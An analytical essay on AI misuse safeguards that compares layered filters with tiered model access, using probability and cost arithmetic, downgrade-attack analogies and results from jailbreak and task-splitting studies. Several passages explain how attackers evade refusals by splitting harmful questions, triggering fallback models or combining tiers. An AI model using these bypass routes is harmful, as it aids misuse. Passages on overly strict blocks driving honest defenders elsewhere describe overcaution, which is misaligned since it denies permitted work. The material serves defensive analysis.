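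The policy also handles comparisons with other models more carefully than the jailbreak scale does. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors' models already pose similar risks, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

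Critics objected most to how the promise itself had changed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have made the condition explicit from the start. The essay, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, had already addressed this kind of complaint. Its Effective Altruism Forum version says the policy had always included language allowing for changes if other developers did not make similar commitments, but concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Both can be right about the text, but the critic has the better case on how much others could rely on the promise. Competitors and governments plan around what they expect a company to do, and many expected a firm limit.

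Researchers at GovAI, a governance research institute, were more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This would repeat the two-company problem, with Anthropic as the rival that others point to.

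Some evidence also suggests that one company's restraint can change what others do. Anthropic said in its February announcement that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies later added comparable classifiers for biological weapons. It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic caused, since all of them faced the same risks and public pressure. But if its example influenced them, counting only the harm that a safeguard directly prevents underestimates the value of acting first.

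Anthropic tried to preserve some of that influence with promises tied to competitors. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a convincing case for safety, it will match their risk reduction for models capable of greatly accelerating AI research, delaying its own models if necessary. In the two-company example, this is a promise to protect if the other company does. It can sustain a good outcome once everyone has reached it, but it does less to bring that outcome about, because a single competitor with weak safeguards is enough to keep the promise from applying. Anthropic separately promises that if it is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

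## What do unequal tiers do to a layered defence?

An attacker has to get past every layer protecting a model, so adding a layer, such as a second classifier that blocks requests, can only make that model harder to misuse. But someone who can't beat the protections on one model may be able to avoid them by using another, so adding a tier can make misuse easier. A company can therefore keep adding safeguards to its best-protected model without making a particular attack any harder.

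In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which builds on a 1983 article by Jack Hirshleifer, the economist Varian imagines a city wall of varying height. The city's safety depends on the wall's lowest point, which makes the wall a weakest-link defence. Security tiers resemble this. If the city has several walls instead, only the highest one matters. Layers are more like this second case, except that a low wall may still stop somebody who got over the high one. The extra walls add less protection if the same people can climb all of them.

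### The arithmetic of layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the basic rule. If each layer misses an attack with probability mᵢ, and the layers fail independently, then the probability that all of them miss it is the product:

P = m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × …

Three independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks therefore let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, or one attack in 1,000.

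An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt can keep trying. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after about 693 attempts, which a program could send quickly. If a company bans an account after 20 blocked requests, the chance falls to about 2% per account, and the attacker would need about 35 accounts to have a 50% chance. Monitoring and account checks are valuable partly because they limit the number of attempts.

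Repeated attempts make attacks much more likely to succeed in practice. Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded with prompt injection about half the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have had about a 7% chance of success.

However, the filters will mostly give the same result each time they check the same message, so sending it 1,000 times does not count as 1,000 independent tries. An attacker with only ten truly different ideas would have about a 1% chance of getting past all three filters.

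### When filters miss the same attacks

The figure of 0.1% is also too low if the filters tend to miss the same requests. The requests that get past the first filter are the best disguised, so a similar filter may also miss them. If the first filter misses 10% and the second and third each miss half of what reaches them, 2.5% get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), 25 times as many as with independent filters.

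The table follows 1,000 disguised harmful requests through three filters, each of which would miss 100 of them if it worked alone.

| | Independent filters | Partly overlapping filters | Filters with identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after the first filter | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Left after the second | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Left after the third | 1 | 25 | 100 |
| Independent tries for an even chance of success | 693 | 28 | 7 |

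A developer who tested each filter separately would find a miss rate of 10% in all three columns. The difference appears only when the developer runs the same attacks against all the filters and checks which attacks they all miss.

Two layers can miss the same attack because they share training data or design. If two classifiers learn from the same collection of artificial conversations, any disguise for a harmful request that is missing from the collection is new to both. A probe that reads a model's internal activity may miss a request that the model itself has failed to recognise as harmful, and the model's refusal training would probably fail on that request too. Timm and colleagues aptly compare layered safeguards to a plane that can land after one engine fails, but a shared weakness can defeat several layers at once, just as contaminated fuel can stop both engines.

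Software engineers faced this problem when they tried to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to a summary in University of Washington course material, versions written separately often contained similar errors. Extra versions might still add some reliability, but less than they would if their failures were independent.

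*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defences against jailbreaks and found that they did not fail independently either. Some harmful behaviours were easier to obtain whichever defence was in place, and these differences in difficulty explained 71% to 83% of the association between failures in pairs of defences, depending on the statistical method. The failures of two different defences overlapped no more than the results of two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, so the study could not show that any two defences shared a weakness specific to them.

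The study also found that four of the seven defences gave the same response as the unprotected model to nearly every adversarial prompt in a shared set. A company using all seven could therefore have only three layers that did much against those prompts. The overlap is harder to measure on a better-protected model because too few attacks succeed for a precise estimate.

Further evidence comes from tests unrelated to attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great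 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Using a different company's model as a second filter may therefore add less variety than it seems to, especially if both models are very capable.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It lists overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. The correlations probably exaggerate the models' similarity, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

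These tests give reason not to assume that safeguards reading the same text fail independently, though none of the tests measured whether classifiers at AI companies miss the same attacks. An identity check is more likely to fail independently, because disguising a request does not help an attacker forge a passport.

### The arithmetic of tiers

For tiers, the calculation uses a minimum instead of a product. An attacker looks for the cheapest tier that is capable enough for the task:

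attacker's cost = lowest cost among tiers whose capability is at least the task's difficulty

In an invented market with three tiers, the top tier has a capability of 10 and safeguards that cost $50,000 to bypass. The middle tier has a capability of 8 and safeguards that cost $300 to bypass. The bottom tier is a downloadable model with a capability of 7 and no working safeguards, so misusing it costs nothing. The ratio between the two dollar amounts is similar to the more than hundredfold gap that Timm and colleagues found between real models.

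| Difficulty of the task | Tiers that can do it | Attacker's cost | Cost if the top tier becomes ten times harder to bypass | Cost if the middle tier becomes as hard to bypass as the top tier is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All three | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 7.5 | Top and middle | $300 | $300 | $50,000 |
| 9 | Top only | $50,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| 11 | None | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |

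Strengthening the top tier protects only the tasks that no other tier can do, which in this example are those with a difficulty above 8 and up to 10. For a task of difficulty 7.5, the company would do better to strengthen the middle tier. No change to either model affects a task of difficulty 6.

Companies tend to focus on the top tier. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. This makes sense if the hardest attacks are also the most harmful, as Anthropic has reason to fear with a model that can find flaws others miss. But easy attacks can be harmful too, and a criminal who uses a well-known flaw to shut down a hospital may need only the bottom tier.

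The protected range also shrinks as other models improve. If someone publishes a downloadable model with a capability of 8.5, anyone can use it for every task up to that level. The middle tier's safeguards then protect nothing, and the top tier's protect only tasks between 8.5 and 10.

More tiers also give attackers more chances to find a weak one. If ten equally capable models each have an independent 10% chance of having an easy bypass, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Varian similarly concluded that weakest-link systems in general become less reliable as more parties join.

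Shared weaknesses make a stack of filters less effective, but across a market they can reduce the chance that at least one model has an easy bypass. If each of ten models has a 10% chance of having one, the chance that at least one does is 65% when their weaknesses are independent and 10% when they are identical. However, if the weaknesses are identical, any bypass that does exist will work on all ten models.

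In Varian's model, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of effort for everyone, because extra effort by the others is wasted. Competing AI companies have this problem, but a company with several tiers controls all of them, so it can strengthen the weakest.

### When an attacker combines tiers

The $50,000 barrier in the example applies only if an attacker gives the whole task to one model. Some tasks of difficulty 9 may consist of a hard part that looks harmless and an openly harmful part with a difficulty of only 6. The attacker can send the hard part to the top tier as an ordinary customer, for perhaps $20, and the harmful part to the free model at no charge. Making the top tier ten times harder to bypass would not raise the total, because the attacker never bypasses it.

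If the harmful part had a difficulty of 7.5, the attacker would also need the middle tier, and the total cost would be $320. If the harmful part were also the hard part, splitting the task would leave the cost at $50,000. The top tier's safeguards therefore protect only against tasks that need the top tier for a recognisably harmful step, which is a smaller set than the table suggests. In the 2024 study of model combinations, a strong partner helped some weak models a great deal and others hardly at all, which suggests that this set depends heavily on the task and the models.

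### Downgrade attacks in cryptography

Cryptographers have long dealt with strong systems that keep a weaker option available. When a browser connects to a website, the two computers agree on which version of an encryption protocol to use, and many still support old versions to communicate with old devices. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) describes how an attacker who controls the network between the browser and the website can interfere with this negotiation, so that both use a weaker mode than the one they support and prefer.

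One such attack, POODLE, took advantage of the fact that some browsers retried a connection with an older version of the protocol if the first attempt failed for any reason. An attacker could make the first attempt fail, then exploit a flaw in the older version to read some of the data, such as cookies containing login passwords.

POODLE resembles the fallback from Claude Fable to an older Opus model, but only for some attacks. In POODLE, a third party pushes an honest user and an honest website into the weaker mode. Prompt injection works the same way, because planted text can trigger a classifier and leave an honest user with a model that is easier to hijack, as Anthropic's tests with fallback switched on suggest. Ordinary misuse is different, because the older model is openly on sale and a customer who wants help with a crime does not need to trick anyone into a downgrade.

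Adding a classifier that stops requests can only help a layered defence, but adding one that passes them to a different model can make some attacks easier because it also opens a route to another tier.

*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) shows how a weak tier can endanger a strong one even when the victim never uses the weak one. The attack decrypted modern web connections by using servers that still accepted SSLv2, an obsolete protocol from the 1990s. It worked because the old and new protocols shared an encryption key, sometimes on different servers. The general version took under eight hours and cost $440 in rented computing. About 17% of web servers still supported SSLv2, but 33% were vulnerable because of shared keys.

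A weak tier is most dangerous to a strong one when the two share something. Without the shared key, an attacker could have broken SSLv2 connections but not used them to break modern ones. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share their weights, so a weakness in the refusal training of one is likely to exist in the other. A downloadable model from an unrelated developer gives attackers another option, but it doesn't make Fable's safeguards easier to defeat.

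DROWN also shows how long old tiers can stay in use. In 1996, two cryptographers predicted that attacks on SSLv2 would become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it, but six million servers still accepted it twenty years later.

### Why attackers may not take the cheapest route

The calculation for tiers assumes that attackers know about every model, compare what each would take to attack and never give up, but few people behave this way. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argued that this kind of reasoning fails when security experts apply it to everyone on the internet. If a defence were worthless unless it stopped every attack, people who took few precautions would suffer constantly, yet most escaped regular harm. One reason is that attackers are scarce. Even if there were two million of them, the internet's two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

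Criminals who want money must also earn more than they spend, including on failed attacks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that someone could break into by learning the name of the owner's dog. This might work occasionally, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. The paper concludes that someone who attacks large numbers of people faces the combined effort of all the defenders, not just the weakest one.

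Small obstacles can prevent a lot of misuse. Someone Fable refuses has to find another model, learn whether it is good enough, and perhaps open an account or rent hardware. Each step takes time, and some leave records that investigators can use. A beginner may not know a better option exists, and a skilled attacker may decide the task is easier without AI.

Suppose 100 people ask a strict model for help with an attack and it refuses. If all of them switched to a model with weaker safeguards that could do the same work, the refusal would prevent nothing. If 90 gave up or chose a model that wasn't capable enough, it would stop 90% of them. That would greatly reduce the harm from a crime such as fraud, where the total damage grows with the number of criminals.

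Reducing the number of people who keep trying would be much less reassuring if a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose each person who continues has an independent 5% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is 99.4% with 100 people and still about 40% with ten. Herley accepted that the stricter view of security applies to a sufficiently motivated attacker. Weakest-link reasoning is therefore a better guide to a state or a committed terrorist group than to most people who try a forbidden request.

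AI may also weaken Herley's argument about cost. Many attacks were once unprofitable at scale because each victim required separate work, such as research for a convincing personal email. AI agents can do some of that work cheaply, so attacks that made sense only against rich targets may become profitable against ordinary people. However, defenders can also use AI to make attacks less profitable, and attackers still have to turn stolen access into money, which Herley considered harder than getting access.

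### How an extra tier can make the public one stricter

Unequal tiers can also make misuse harder, because they let a company keep its public model strict. If a company sells only one version, and that version writes attack code for penetration testers, a criminal can get the same help by buying a subscription.

With a separate tier for vetted specialists, the company can block this work on the public model. A criminal might then have to spend $50,000 on a jailbreak or, say, $20,000 on a convincing fake security firm. The cheapest route now costs $20,000, which is more than before. The increase comes from the stricter public tier, because adding a tier can't raise the attacker's minimum cost if the other tiers stay the same.

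How much an attacker gains from a weaker tier depends on the vetting. If someone can steal a specialist's key for $100, the new minimum cost of an attack is $100. The gain also depends on what else is available, since a criminal has no reason to set up a fake security firm to pass the vetting if a downloadable model can write the same code.

### Evidence that would decide between the two views

The two views lead to different predictions for when a company strengthens the protections on one tier. If attackers usually switch to the easiest model to misuse that can still do the task, misuse in that tier should fall while misuse of other models rises by about the same amount. If many attackers give up instead, total misuse should fall.

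A company could test part of this by tracking what users do after it blocks a request. Some will stop, some will return to ordinary work and others will send the same request to one of the company's older models. Innocent users blocked by mistake may also switch models, so the company would have to distinguish them from attackers. It also couldn't see what people do on a competitor's model or on their own machines. To fill those gaps, companies would need to compare data on suspicious accounts, and investigators would need to identify the models used in real attacks.

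The reports of criminals using cheap open models, resold access and older models give some support to the weakest-link view. But incident reports leave out people who gave up after a refusal, because their attempts had no victims. The reports also rarely establish whether attackers tried a better-protected model first.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June, which lasted almost three weeks, is a poor test of whether misuse moves to other models when one is withdrawn. Fable had been available for only three days, with strong safeguards, so there was probably little misuse to move. Retiring an older model that criminals already use would be more informative. If attacks of the same kind continued at the same rate with other models, that would mean the retired model's weak safeguards had made little difference to the total.

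Counting attacks before and after a change would not work for biological and chemical weapons, because serious attempts are too rare. Researchers would instead have to find the least protected model that can help with each difficult step, and test combinations of models, since the easiest route might use several.

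## Which measures narrow the gaps, and how well do they work?

AI companies can narrow the gaps between tiers by testing their models together, watching what users do over time, agreeing on minimum protections and dealing with old models. Most of these measures stop some attackers, but few apply to models that people have already downloaded, and several reduce honest users' privacy or access.

### Testing the whole deployment

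A company that tests only its newest model learns little about the older fallback model that answers blocked requests, or about what an attacker could do with both. The test settings matter too. Claude Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks in a launch test, but Anthropic blocked flagged requests in that test, whereas its apps passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. The result shows that the classifiers recognised the tasks, but not how far an app user would have got with Opus's help. Anthropic later tested Fable 5.1 for prompt injection with fallback switched on, and its figures then showed the fallback model's weakness for the first time.

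Combinations of models are harder to cover because there are so many. Ten models form 45 pairs, or 90 if it matters which partner does the difficult part. A company could still usefully test its new model paired with the most capable model that rarely refuses, then test that partner alone for comparison. The published results of the Trajectory Labs exercise don't include this comparison.

Outside testers need broad access to do this work. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic has embedded evaluators from organisations including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators are well placed to compare versions with and without safeguards. But each extra person with such access is another possible source of a leak, as the contractor who reached Mythos Preview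 demonstrated.

### How much a protected model adds

Suppose someone wants a remote job under a false identity. A model would probably refuse to help with the fraud, but it would write a cover letter and suggest answers to interview questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, use a real case of this kind to argue that safeguards should consider a user's history. They built a test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (a stateful defence is one that remembers earlier requests). It measures what a protected model adds to an attacker's own weak model:

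uplift = success rate with the protected model − success rate of the weak model alone

The test needs questions that are too hard for the weak model and harmful enough for the protected model to refuse. Existing questions rarely met both conditions. On one leading set, two Claude Sonnet models refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from that set into 4,800 more dangerous drafts. They kept the 4,042 drafts for which three strong models agreed on the answer, and then narrowed those to the 1,227 that Claude Sonnet refused. Finally, they removed questions that weak models could answer, which left 50 on biosecurity and some on cybersecurity.

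The attacker's model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that did little better than guessing. It split each biosecurity question into parts that looked harmless, sent them to a protected model and combined the answers. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Protected model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
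| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models, but that resistance protected it much less when a question was split into parts. Its refusals still had some effect, since it answered only about half of the parts. On harmless questions that a model would answer anyway, splitting gave worse results than asking directly, so splitting seems to help by getting around refusals, not by putting extra work into each question.

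The size of the gain depends on the attacker's starting point. The researchers removed questions that weak models could answer, which guaranteed a low starting score. They also used the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 to determine the correct answers. An attacker with the hardware to run either would hardly have needed a protected model for these questions. The study is strong evidence that splitting gets knowledge past refusals, but weaker evidence that it gave well-equipped attackers anything new.

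### Detecting users instead of requests

Brown and colleagues scored each detector by its chance of ranking a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, a small classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

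The next versions of the detectors also consider a user's earlier requests. A simple version reads only the latest ones, so an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the revealing ones out of view. A better version keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from the user's whole history and judges them together. With this record, the larger model Llama 3 70B improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests that the record helps most when the model can recognize how the requests fit together.

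A score of 0.86 is too low for automatic bans. If the scores of attackers and innocent users follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 45% of attackers and wrongly flag 5% of innocent users. Among a million users of whom 100 are attackers, it would flag about 45 attackers and 50,000 innocent people. A company could use it to choose accounts for closer review, though that would still be a lot of accounts to review.

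Real traffic may be easier to sort than the study's examples, because the harmless requests in its test of single-request detection covered the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones. But attackers can hide a few harmful requests among many harmless ones, which in the study considerably increased false alarms even for the better version.

### Keeping customers' data

A system that tracks users needs a record of what they asked. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar capability, including traffic through cloud resellers. It promised to log all human access to the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new Claude models on it.

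Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, argues that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each interaction and immediately discards it can't detect the pattern. Some of the misuse Anthropic had observed also involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. The argument is sound, and Brown and colleagues' results support it, but Anthropic didn't say how many attacks the stored data had revealed.

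Businesses objected strongly to the data retention rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode existing contracts under which Anthropic kept no data, and that customers could not opt out. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft had restricted internal use. The rule was meant to make the strongest tier safer, but it gave some honest customers a reason to stay on earlier Claude models, where eligible customers could keep their old privacy terms.

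Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer. The customer's staff, rather than Anthropic's, review these warnings.

Warning the customer should work well against a thief who has stolen a company's credentials, because the company will want to know. It would work less well when the customer is the attacker, such as a fake security firm, since the warning would go to the attacker. Keeping records in separate accounts may also make it harder to connect suspicious activity across customers.

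Willing's headline overstates the change. According to Anthropic's help page *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default in November. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without retention for their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, but Anthropic has temporarily given up the stored record it described as necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

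OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across interactions while keeping the promise not to retain prompts or answers. OpenAI now lists the system as a data setting in its developer documentation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. This signal protects privacy better than a full record but gives investigators less information for understanding a new attack.

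### Attackers with several accounts

Brown and colleagues assumed that a company could trace all of a person's requests to that person. If an attacker spreads 30 revealing requests evenly over ten accounts, a system that examines each account separately will find only three in each. Companies can sometimes link accounts by their behaviour, as Anthropic did with distillation campaigns, but one small task leaves far less evidence for linking them.

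Spreading the work over several companies makes it even harder to detect, because none of them has the full record. The companies could pool their customers' conversations, but the businesses that objected to one company storing their data for 30 days would hardly accept several companies sharing it.

Identity checks make extra accounts expensive. In the earlier example of layered filters, an attacker whose accounts were each banned after 20 blocked requests needed about 35 accounts for an even chance of success. Suppose, with invented prices, that an account costs $1 without an identity check and that a false identity convincing enough to pass one costs $200. The checks would then raise the attacker's total cost from $35 to $7,000. This makes bans a stronger deterrent, but the checks do little unless monitoring detects misuse so that accounts can be banned.

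*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI models during use rather than training. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but Ansari found that this readiness holds only when the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. The readiness ratings measure whether the technology exists, not how much misuse it prevents.

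Researchers have proposed that cloud companies verify customers as banks do, but Ansari notes that this is easier for a few large customers training models than for huge numbers of small, automated requests. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes more on privacy than monitoring training does.

### A common minimum

Monitoring at one company does little if a competitor's model answers harmful requests after a simple jailbreak. To address this, FAR.AI proposes the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their July leaderboard. The standard requires a model's safeguards to keep well-known or easily discovered jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

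They recommend five ways to get there:

- Monitor the model's reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan before the answer does. A user can ask for an answer in code, but the reasoning does not need to follow such instructions.
- Monitor the model's internal activity. Detectors trained on it can be harder to fool than filters that see only text.
- Filter requests and answers separately, taking earlier messages into account and recognising common ways of encoding text.
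- Train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't switch off its safety rules.
- Test combinations of jailbreak techniques, because they often work better together.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak in FAR.AI's test, so the standard is achievable, but the effort required is less clear. Timm and colleagues write that developers can meet it simply by adopting publicly described defences, but also that the strongest safeguards seem to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement. A company starting now can learn from that work but should still expect to spend time on tuning and testing.

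The standard is deliberately low. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and passing it does not make a model secure. It would also do little about split tasks. It would mainly make the weaker commercial models harder to misuse, and these are often the easiest way to do a task that open-weight models can't yet do. It would help less with open-weight models, because their users can leave out the recommended filters and monitors.

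### Sharing reports of bypasses

Some techniques in FAR.AI's collection made attacks on vulnerable models more successful in every field, while others helped only in particular cases. So when one company discovers a bypass, others have good reason to test for it. FAR.AI gave the leading developers an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It now offers that report on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

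The best evidence that such reports lead to repairs is that Anthropic introduced a new classifier in response to Amazon's bypass of Fable 5. But the suspension that followed the report could make companies more reluctant to share the next one. Sharing also creates a security risk, because anyone who obtains a detailed report can use it as instructions. FAR.AI limits this risk by checking who is asking and leaving operational details out of the public version.

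### Retiring or re-protecting old models

A company can add classifiers to an old model without retraining it, as long as the model still runs on the company's servers. The classifiers use more computing power and block more requests, which customers may have stayed with the old model to avoid. Retiring the model closes the gap completely, but customers then have to rebuild and retest their software.

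Anthropic kept Fable 5 on the list of models covered by its retention rule after Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came out, so customers cannot avoid the rule by choosing the earlier version. This is a good way to handle ageing models, but the rule does not apply to Claude models that were never on the list, such as Opus 4.6, which has weaker cyber safeguards.

The benefit of protecting an old model fades as open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, new cyber safeguards on a model older than that will mostly stop people who can't or won't run one. Companies would gain more by protecting each model properly from release and keeping those protections in place after releasing its successor.

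### What current rules require

Most laws on advanced AI apply to a company or a trained model and barely address differences between versions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

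These duties make a company's plans easier to examine, but they do not require it to protect an older model as well as a newer one. A company could probably comply while openly leaving the older model weaker. The Illinois audits could help if a company's published framework promised to test fallbacks, old models and combinations, because auditors could then check whether it did.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ansari criticises this threshold for ignoring what happens after training. For example, Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so they fall on the same side of any training threshold, even though their protections are very different. The criticism applies more to the threshold that triggers the duties than to the duties themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example,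 lists limiting access to vetted users among the safeguards a developer might choose. The code treats tiers as a way to reduce risk but does not require them to be equally strong.

The gap is clearer for modified models. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that, under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Removing a model's refusals takes too little computing to count as significant. Smaller models that people run on their own machines may also fall below the threshold for systemic risk.

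The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These could cover weaker tiers, but companies do not have them yet.

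### Anthropic's pause on general releases

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with broad, imprecise classifiers because it did not want to wait for better ones. By November, it had instead paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explaining that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the aim as ensuring that safety measures keep up with development.

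CyberScoop did not clearly distinguish this pause from a six-week delay in training the next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. The length of the release pause depends on when the classifiers improve.

The pause keeps a more capable model away from the public until Anthropic can protect it better. It leaves the existing gaps unchanged, because Fable 5.2 and the older Claude models remain on sale. The word "general" also allows a limited release to vetted customers, which would widen the difference between what they and the public can use.

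The pause delays Anthropic's launches, and competitors can reduce its benefit by releasing equally capable models with weaker safeguards. Amodei hopes other companies will follow, and he has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and control the pace of development. A law could apply the same conditions to every developer in its jurisdiction, which a voluntary pause can't do.

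### The case against tighter access

Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative can move risk instead of reducing it. People who can't get a well-monitored model may turn to an open-weight model, a provider in another country or an unofficial channel, where nobody is watching for misuse. This matters most in countries without the hardware to train their own models, because open-weight models are one of their few ways to use advanced AI without depending on foreign companies.

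Gomes offers two main kinds of evidence. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools. Between October 2024 and May 2025, a smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. Both show that people get around restrictions when they badly want something restricted. Neither measures how many people blocked by a model's safeguards switch to a less protected model, or how many of those who switch are dangerous.

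Defenders have a similar complaint. Forrester warned that Mythos, which requires approval and a large budget, would widen the gap between well-funded security teams and everyone else. It also predicted that the first document most security teams shared after Fable's release would be a collection of prompts for getting around the fallback. If so, overly strict safeguards encourage honest professionals to develop and share the bypasses that attackers need. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model after the July break-in, which shows that blocked defenders do turn to other models.

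The best reply is that safeguards can become more precise without becoming weaker, and that vetted access can serve people whose work is dual use. Anthropic has reduced mistaken blocks and let individuals apply for Defense Access. Gomes's argument is compatible with this, since he expects monitored services with subsidised access to keep more people where they can be overseen. Vetting alone won't answer the objection if small hospitals and independent researchers can't afford the model or wait for approval.

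For models that people run themselves, Gomes proposes building controls into the hardware, with chips that can verify what they run and limits on unverified work. These controls could reach downloaded models, which the other measures mostly cannot. But replacing the chips already in use would take a long time, and the approach would require international agreement and strong protection against governments using the controls for surveillance.
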